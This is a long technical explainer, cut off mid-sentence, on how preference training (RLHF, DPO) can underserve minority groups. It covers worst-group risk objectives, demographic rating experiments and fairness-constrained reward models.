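# Protecting the worst-off group in AI alignment: risk measures over policies and the fairness they guarantee

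## How preference training can leave a group out, and how risk is measured over policies

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of that work happens in preference training. People mark the better of two responses, and developers adjust the model to give more responses like the ones people chose. Developers usually pool all these judgements, so where people disagree, the model may serve the largest group well and a smaller one poorly.

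Researchers have proposed remedies based on risk, which in statistics means expected loss. These methods calculate a model's expected loss for each group, then choose the model that minimizes the largest group loss, or one that does well on some other summary of the group losses. The groups are usually preference groups, meaning people assumed to share preferences over responses. A preference group need not match a demographic group, whose members share an attribute such as age, gender, ethnicity or country.

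### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability π(y | x) of each response y to a prompt x. A model trained only on raw text mostly continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 and then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of good answers. The resulting model is the reference policy, π₀, from which preference training starts.

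Next come the comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. To turn picks into numbers, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

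A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

In the last step an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

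average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler penalty. It averages log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it has seen, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. β sets the strength of the penalty.

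This three-step method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reported that labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised objective,

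π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes a difference. That leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

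Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same pool of comparisons, so pooling affects it in the same way.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 follow that order and use DPO for the preference stage, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Much of OLMo 3's preference data involves no human judge. In 125,000 of its pairs, the preferred response comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1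 chose the preferred responses. People's preferences can then reach the final model only indirectly, through the models that wrote and judged the responses, which makes it hard to say what share of the influence a given group has. Most methods for protecting groups assume the simpler case in which people compare the responses.

### What pooling does to a small group

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Group A is 80% of users and values them at 1, 0 and 0.7. Group B is the other 20% and values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Each group's favourite is worthless to the other, but c is a compromise that both like fairly well.

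Suppose every user compares every pair and picks the response they value more. In the pooled data, a beats b 80% of the time, a beats c 80% of the time, and c beats b 80% of the time. The percentages would be the same if all users shared group A's ranking but chose wrongly 20% of the time, so a consistent minority can't be distinguished from careless labelling unless the data record who made each comparison.

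Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues give a general formula for this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). If η(u) is the share of the feedback that comes from group u, and p_u is that group's probability of preferring one response to another, the pooled probability is the sum over groups of η(u) · p_u. They show that the reward model's loss is lowest when its predictions equal this mixture, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the feedback. They also prove that one reward model must therefore fail some groups. A group's share of the feedback can differ from its share of the users. If group B supplied only 5% of the comparisons, its weight would be 5%, even though it makes up a fifth of the users.

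*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry reward usually cannot match the mixture exactly. In the example, a reward that put both "a over c" and "c over b" at the correct 80% would put "a over b" at 94%, when the correct figure is also 80%. The closest fit gives a, c and b rewards of about 0.97, 0 and −0.97. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled training still ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Here a wins 80% of its comparisons, c 50% and b 20%.

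If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β = 1, the trained policy produces response a 66% of the time, response c 25% and response b 9%. At β = 0.1, it produces response a over 99.9% of the time. The Kullback-Leibler penalty limits how far the policy moves towards the majority's favourite, but the policy still moves that way.

Pooling comparisons also discards information about how much people care. Imagine a college admissions chatbot whose makers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, say, 80% of the customers are well-off, most of the feedback favours other content, and training removes the information. The majority gains slightly, while the poorer students lose something they may need to afford college. Keeping the information would give a higher average benefit. But Siththaranjan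 and colleagues, who devised this example, prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two-group example shows why, since every comparison would come out the same if group B valued response a at −10 instead of 0.

Noise in people's choices helps less here than one might expect. Under Bradley-Terry, people with strong preferences choose more consistently, so the data does reflect how strongly they feel. But *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that, for normally distributed data, the pooled fit weights each user according to the slope of the logistic curve at that user's preferences. The curve is flat at its ends, so users with the strongest preferences get the least weight, and their weight approaches zero as their preferences grow stronger.

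The largest group does not always win under this rule. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who want summaries. One type strongly favours long ones (rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), another strongly favours short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, yet DPO ranks medium first because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats preference training as an implicit vote. It lists the erasure of rare but important preferences among the risks.

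Recording who made each comparison solves part of the problem. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two equal parties that rank three responses in opposite orders but both value the middle one at half. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair of responses ties, so a reward model cannot identify the middle response as the compromise. Training a separate reward model for each party makes the compromise easy to identify. Such methods remain mostly in research papers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that developers have yet to apply work on social choice and pluralism to broadly available models.

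### Group risk

Once the groups are separate, each policy π has a group risk R_g(π) for each group g, which is the loss to that group averaged over prompts and π's responses. In the example, the loss is 1 minus the value, so a user who gets their favourite response has a loss of 0. The idea comes from research on fairness in prediction, where *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a model's average error on the members of a group.

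A table with a row per policy and a column per group then holds everything the methods need:

| What users receive | Risk to A (80%) | Risk to B (20%) | Average over users | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Always b | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Always c | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| c with probability 10/11, b with 1/11 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
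| A gets a, B gets b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison excludes the last row, which requires knowing who is asking. Minimising the average risk over users selects "always a", which pooled training also tends towards. The worst-group objective selects the policy whose largest group risk is smallest, which is a mixture of b and c. If the policy gives c with probability p and b otherwise, group A's risk is 1 − 0.7p and group B's is 0.4p. These are equal at p = 10/11, where both are 4/11, or about 0.364. To see that this is optimal, suppose A's risk has weight 4/11 and B's has weight 7/11. Response a then has a weighted average risk of 0.636, while b and c both have 0.364. No mixture of responses can average less than 0.364, so none can push both groups below it.

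The last step, from "always c" to the mixture, lowers group B's risk by 0.036 but raises group A's by 0.064, and A has four times as many members. Someone who cares a lot about the worst-off group, but not only about that group, would probably stop at "always c".

The average needs only differences in value within each group, but the worst-group objective also compares levels between groups, and preference comparisons contain no information about levels. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices. If we add 0.5 to each of group B's values, making them 0.5, 1.5 and 1.1, the policy with the best worst-group value becomes a with probability 4/9 and c with probability 5/9. On the original scale, group B's risk rises from 0.364 to 0.667. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version: under mild conditions, only a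 weighted average of the groups' rewards gives the same answer for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons, which rules out the worst-group objective. Zhong and colleagues fix the scale in advance and state their guarantees relative to it. Any claim to have protected the worst-off group therefore depends on a decision, not determined by the data, about what counts as equally well off.

### What a developer can deploy

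The simplest option is to deploy one shared policy, which gives every user the same response probabilities. Examples are "always c" and the trained policy that gave response a 66% of the time. The second can be deployed as a single policy because a language model's output is already partly random.

A lottery chooses at random among responses or whole policies, with fixed odds that are the same for every user. For a single prompt, a lottery over responses is equivalent to a shared policy that spreads its probability over them. A lottery and a single trained policy can differ in practice when the options are separately trained models. One network could in principle match the mixture, but training might not achieve this, whereas a developer who already has the models can pick one at random. The algorithm of Diana and colleagues outputs such a lottery over the models from its successive training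 rounds.

A lottery's risk for each group is the weighted average of its components' risks, so its average risk over users can never be lower than that of its best component. Its risk for the worst-off group can be lower, as the drop from 0.4 to 0.364 shows. Randomizing does not always help, since the coin flip between a and b gives both groups the same risk but leaves both worse off than c does. The timing of the draw also matters to individuals. If a provider flips the coin once per account, half of group B gets a worthless response every time, although the group's risk is still 0.5.

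A group-conditioned policy takes the user's group as an input and can answer groups differently. In the example it gives each group its favourite, and both risks fall to zero, which no lottery can match. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show the same advantage with two equally common types of user, each of which values a different one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. Every lottery yields an average value of one half, while a policy conditioned on type yields 1. They argue that chatbots with user accounts often have the necessary information in custom instructions, settings and memory of past conversations. A single model can serve all groups, as in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which trains one model with the group's label added to the prompt. Separate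 models for each group also work if something directs each user to the right one.

The provider's guess about a user's group need not be perfect. In the example, a wrong guess adds one point to the user's loss, so each group's risk equals the rate at which the provider misidentifies its members. The group-conditioned policy gives the worst-off group a lower risk than the best lottery does as long as that rate stays below 36% in both groups. An overall error rate would be misleading here, because a provider that assigns everyone to group A is right about 80% of users but is following the "always a" policy.

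There are good reasons to do without the group label. Diana and colleagues point out that using a protected attribute such as race as an input is illegal in some areas of prediction, including credit and insurance. Their method needs group labels only during training. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, if a group prefers a false answer when it asks a medical question, a policy that gives that answer would have a low risk for the group.

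### Risk across groups and risk across responses

Papers on "risk-averse" training of language models often measure risk over a single model's responses rather than over policies. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the random responses that a model gives to one prompt and train the model to raise the average score of the worst fraction, a measure known as conditional value at risk. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) did this earlier for a fixed fraction. Both papers aim to prevent rare toxic outputs that a good average would hide. The scores do not distinguish between groups of users.

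A policy can avoid one kind of risk entirely and still carry a lot of the other. "Always a" gives the same response every time, so its worst outputs score as well as its best under a reward model fitted to the pool, yet group B's risk is 1. The coin flip between a and b is even across groups, but half of its responses are worthless to any given user.

The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues comes closer to addressing risk across groups. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, to reflect disagreement among annotators or among the instructions they followed. They trained it on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring by the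 bottom 1% reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

A low score of this kind means that some people object strongly to a response, but they may not be the same people from one prompt to the next. Suppose a fifth of users find each response worthless and the rest are fully satisfied. If the objectors change at random with every prompt, each group's risk is 0.2. If they are always group B, that group's risk is 1 and every other group's is 0, even though the spread of scores at each prompt is the same.

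## Do demographic groups want different things? An experiment with 1,095 raters

To calculate a group's risk, a developer must first decide who belongs to it. Demographic groups are the easiest to record, because annotators can give their age or gender on a form. But these groups only help if their members want similar things from a model and outsiders want something else. Early surveys compared opinions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that in 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found large gaps between the opinions of language models and those of US demographic groups, even when the researchers steered the models towards a group.

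Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on the feedback of separate groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person read five responses and rated each one on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a small uncensored model, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so that raters would see a range of views. About 68% of the participants were White and 13% were Black, and 19% leaned conservative.

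### How far the ratings differed

The researchers estimated how each attribute shifted the ratings while holding the others constant. They write that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If half of women rate a response above some level of toxicity, an 18% drop in the odds means 45% of men do. The last column below shows the other results converted in the same way.

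| Comparison | Rating | Odds ratio | Share of the first group giving a high rating, if 50% of the second group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
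| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |
| Germany and the United States | All five | 0.86 to 1.08 (none significant) | 46% to 52% |

The groups overlap heavily. If we pick a man and a woman at random and show them the same response, the odds ratio implies that the woman will give the higher toxicity rating at most about 53% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers tested 70 differences and found seven that were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. Five of these are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the two political differences are the weakest.

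The gender gap may also be larger here than it would be on other topics, because every prompt in this experiment was about gender. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that demographic effects seem strongest when the text concerns the rater's own attribute.

Two groups can differ in their average ratings and still prefer the same responses. If men scored every response lower for toxicity than women did, by the same small amount, both groups would rank the responses identically. The regression estimates only this kind of uniform shift. Training is a better test because DPO learns from which of two responses a group rated higher.

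### Models trained on one group's feedback

For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

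Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, but each appeared on only one of the two measures. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

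So the choice of raters affects the model. The experiment doesn't establish whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models by one standard and the groups never rated them. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but a conservative and a liberal might disagree about what counts as emotionally aware. If GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to the liberal one, the models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher even if each group preferred its own. The experiment therefore doesn't measure group risk, which depends on the group's own losses.

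Some of the gap may also come from which responses each group happened to see. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings per dimension, so they rated at most 39% of the 1,761 responses, and an equal-sized White sample would have rated a different selection. The agreement across seven models does not rule this out, since all seven learned from the same ratings. Training models on two random halves of the participants would have shown how large a gap arises by chance.

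### Technical choices often mattered more

The same researchers varied how they processed the ratings. The table compares the resulting differences with those from the choice of group.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | not significant | 0.046 |
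| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | not tested |
| All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 | not tested |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 | not tested |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to a prompt (the "group" in its name) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the researchers trained for both goals at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 compared with the untrained model, and GRPO by only 0.020.

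So the choice of group mattered about as much as the choice of rating scale, and less than the choice of algorithm or how disagreement among raters was handled. A developer who recruits a balanced set of raters but reduces their answers to a majority vote may lose more than the recruitment gained, at least as measured with GPT-4o-mini.

Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242. Averaging the ratings of each response lowered it by 0.229, using a majority vote by 0.158, using one rater's answer by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, though even a one-point difference counted as disagreement. The unanimity rule therefore discarded most of the data, which probably explains much of its poor result. The amount of data can't explain why averaging beat the majority vote, since both leave one label per response, but the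 average keeps some information about how strongly people felt.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries information about safety, and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first point seems right. But training on the average rating, which doesn't record who disagreed, worked almost as well as training on all the ratings, and even using all the ratings is a form of pooling. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using graded judgements than for any benefit to smaller groups.

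### Most of the variation lies within groups

Within each group, raters agreed only moderately about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.38 among both women and men. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

A group can have low internal agreement and still differ from everyone else, so the useful comparison is between agreement inside the group and agreement with outsiders. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the ratio of the first to the second for people who judged the safety of AI-generated images. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.03 for Generation Z, so members of each group agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders. Some narrower groups were more cohesive, such as Black members of Generation Z, with a ratio of 1.38. These groups overlap with broader ones, which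 complicates any guarantee for each group. The later discussion of groupwise learning from human feedback covers this problem.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides the broadest measurement. It reanalyses eight datasets in which people from several countries rated text or images for safety, offensiveness or similar qualities, using a statistical model that separates how harsh each rater is in general from how bad each item is. Adding the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, where recorded, reduced the unexplained variation in harshness between raters by about 5% on average, and by no more than 10.5% in any dataset. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries by shared values and history, also accounted for about 5%.

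General harshness is again a matter of level, so groups that are equally harsh on average can still disagree about particular items. To look for such disagreements, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their populations lean secular or traditional and whether they put more weight on self-expression or on survival. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one quadrant. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a hostile comment about the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The method accepts as few as three raters per quadrant, so some of these cases must be due to chance, and a stricter threshold cuts the overall rate to about 3%. Even so, they show a weakness of group risk. Because it averages over prompts,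 a policy could handle religion badly for one group and barely change that group's average.

Which attribute matters most depends on what people are judging. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at a time and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small changes in preference can move a model several places. By contrast, Ali and colleagues found an age effect only for helpfulness. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant difference by race, gender or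 age in whether people like a chatbot to sound human.

Country is no more reliable as a stand-in for values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose among responses written to express different values. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four quadrants that Saakyan and colleagues later used for whole countries. In the same study, the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. Raters can't choose a response they aren't shown, so data collected this way may make groups look more alike than they are.

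Asking a language model to play the members of a group creates the opposite error. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the answers models give when simulating those people. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. A developer who tested a policy on simulated groups would see much sharper divisions than actually exist.

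### What this means for the worst-group objective

A small change to the earlier example shows what can go wrong when demographic groups stand in for preference groups. As before, 80% of users belong to group A, who want response a, and 20% to group B, who want response b, with c as a compromise. Now suppose the developer records only gender, half of the users are women, and group B makes up 25% of the women and 15% of the men. "Always a" then has a risk of 0.25 for women and 0.15 for men, while "always c" has a risk of 0.325 for women and 0.315 for men. "Always a" is optimal under the worst-group objective because no other policy gives women a lower risk. Both genders do fairly well on average, but every member of group B gets a worthless response.

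The calculation is correct for the groups it was given, but it fails group B because group B, which pooling disregards, is a minority within each gender. Using more attributes would help only if some combination of them identified group B, and each added attribute leaves fewer raters per group. Some methods, such as the one that trains a policy for each hidden preference type, instead look for preference groups in the comparisons themselves.

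One could also skip groups and adapt the model to each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on that person's own earlier ratings as well as everyone else's, another was trained on the pooled ratings alone, a third was given a description of the person in its prompt, and the fourth was an off-the-shelf model. People preferred both models trained on the ratings to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally ahead of the pooled one.

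This is some evidence that pooling feedback from a diverse population does most people little harm. The result may also understate what personalisation can do, since the original dataset held only about 46 ratings per person. An average over 530 people could also hide a large gain for the few people with unusual preferences, whom a worst-group objective is meant to protect.

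## Equal rates across groups: reward models trained under fairness constraints

A parity constraint requires some rate, such as accuracy, to be nearly equal in every demographic group. A developer can impose one instead of minimising the largest group risk. The usual versions come from work on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Researchers can check each of those decisions against a true outcome, such as whether the person repaid. A preference between two chatbot responses has no such outcome, which makes the constraints harder to interpret.

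### The standard definitions

Write A for a person's group, Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defined, requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

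P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1 this is the true positive rate, and with y = 0 the false positive rate.

Calibration within groups applies to a score s that estimates the chance of repayment. It requires P(Y = 1 | s, A = a) = s for every group a, so among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of each group should repay. For yes/no decisions, the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group.

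Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group 1, 50 would repay, and in group 2 only 20 would. In group 1, the lender approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would not. The table shows three ways of treating group 2.

| | Approved | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would not | Would repay, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
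| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group 2, demographic parity | 50% | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Group 2, equalised odds | 32% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group 2, predictive parity | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |

### Why the definitions conflict

No row for group 2 matches group 1 in every column, and no cleverer rule would fix this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links the columns. If p is the group's base rate (the share who would repay), t the true positive rate and v the share of approved borrowers who repay, then

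false positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t

The first factor is 1 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 2. If t and v are the same in both groups, group 2's false positive rate has to be a quarter of group 1's, which is the 5% in the last row.

Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If, for example, the tool flagged 70% of reoffenders in each group and 65% of the people it flagged in each group went on to reoffend, the false positive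 rate would have to be 39% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration within groups, the same average score for both groups' good borrowers, and the same average score for both groups' bad borrowers. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let good borrowers average u in both groups and bad borrowers average w. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

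0.5u + 0.5w = 0.5
0.2u + 0.8w = 0.2

The only solution is u = 1 and w = 0, which is perfect prediction. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, but parity requires equal averages. If the groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, equal approval rates require 0.5t + 0.5f = 0.2t + 0.8f. That gives t = f, so the lender would have to approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

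### Counterfactual fairness

The definitions so far compare groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead consider one person at a time, and call a decision fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about which variables affect which, including unobserved background factors U. The condition is

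P(Ŷ with A set to a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ | X = x, A = a)

where X is everything else observed about the person. Setting A to a′ also changes whatever depends on A, while U stays as it was.

In their example, a car insurer charges extra for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The extra charge is therefore unfair to them, even though the insurer doesn't use race. In a linear version, a formula that uses both race and colour is fair, because it can discount the part of the colour preference that race explains.

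*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are basically equivalent. This is partly right, because when no hidden factor influences both group membership and the other variables, a counterfactually fair rule also produces equal approval rates. But a rule can produce equal approval rates without being counterfactually fair. For example, a lender could approve people in group 1 born on even dates and people in group 2 born on odd dates. Each group would have an approval rate of about 50%, yet everyone's result would flip if their group changed.

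### From ranking responses to classifying them

*Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization*, by Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, introduces FARO, a method that applies such definitions to reward models. Each item in the data contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺, a rejected response y⁻, a sensitive attribute S that should not affect the reward, and a permitted attribute K that may. For example, an educational chatbot's academic advice might depend on a student's age but not on their gender.

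A reward model outputs scores, but comparing two scores gives a yes/no prediction: Ŷ = 1 if r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻), and 0 otherwise. The human label Y is 1 when people preferred the response listed first. The definitions then become limits on how far a rate may vary between groups:

| Criterion | Rate that must be nearly equal for every group i |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = i) |
| Equalised odds | P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = i, Y = y), for each y |
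| "Counterfactual fairness" | P(Ŷ = 1 \| S = i, K = k), for each k |

The last criterion compares groups only among people with the same permitted attribute, unlike the causal criterion. Choi and colleagues elsewhere call it conditional fairness, which describes it better. If an insurer counts car colour as a permitted attribute, charging extra for red cars satisfies the criterion, although Kusner and colleagues use this practice to illustrate unfairness.

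The meaning of demographic parity here depends on the order of the responses in each pair. Choi and colleagues put the preferred response first, so Y is always 1, and the rate at which the reward model picks the first response is its accuracy on the group's choices. Demographic parity and equalised odds then both mean equal accuracy across groups. If the order within each pair were random, any reward model would pick the first response about half the time for every group, and demographic parity would hold automatically.

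The order of the responses could also carry meaning. Suppose the franker response always comes first, and one group prefers it in 80% of pairs and another in 30%. Demographic parity would require the reward model to score the franker response higher equally often for both groups. Removing this difference would defeat the purpose of learning people's preferences, because it reflects what they want, whereas a difference in base rates in the loan example might reflect past injustice that a lender should not repeat.

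### The training loop

Ŷ is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, so it gives the training algorithm no useful gradient. Choi and colleagues therefore replace it with the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability for y⁺ over y⁻. For demographic parity, q_i is the average of this probability over group i's pairs.

The method picks one group as an anchor and requires |q₁ − q_i| ≤ γ_i for each other group i, where γ_i is a tolerance. With nine groups, such as three genders in each of three employment statuses, this takes 16 one-sided constraints, whereas comparing every pair would take 72. The drawback is looser control over differences between the other groups. If each may differ from the anchor by up to 0.02, two of them may differ from each other by up to 0.04.

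The full objective is

min over φ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(φ) + Σ λ_j C_j(φ)

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters, L is its usual loss, C_j is the amount by which it violates constraint j, and λ_j is the penalty on that violation. This is a Lagrangian, the standard way to turn constraints into penalties.

All penalties start at zero, so the first round trains an ordinary reward model. The algorithm then raises the penalty on each violated constraint in proportion to the violation and lowers it on constraints met with slack, keeping every penalty between zero and a cap R. Suppose the averages are 0.75 for group 1 and 0.65 for group 2, with a tolerance of 0.02. The gap of 0.10 exceeds the tolerance by 0.08, so with a step size of 5 the penalty becomes 0.4. In the next round, closing the gap by 0.01 offsets up to 0.004 of extra loss. Each round trains the model afresh until the loss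 nearly stops changing. After T rounds, the algorithm returns either the average of the parameters from all rounds or the parameters from the round that does best on validation data.

Choi and colleagues also add the same penalties directly to DPO, whose policy ratios serve as rewards.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The method comes with a certificate, meaning a proven bound on unfairness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between groups exceeds its tolerance by at most

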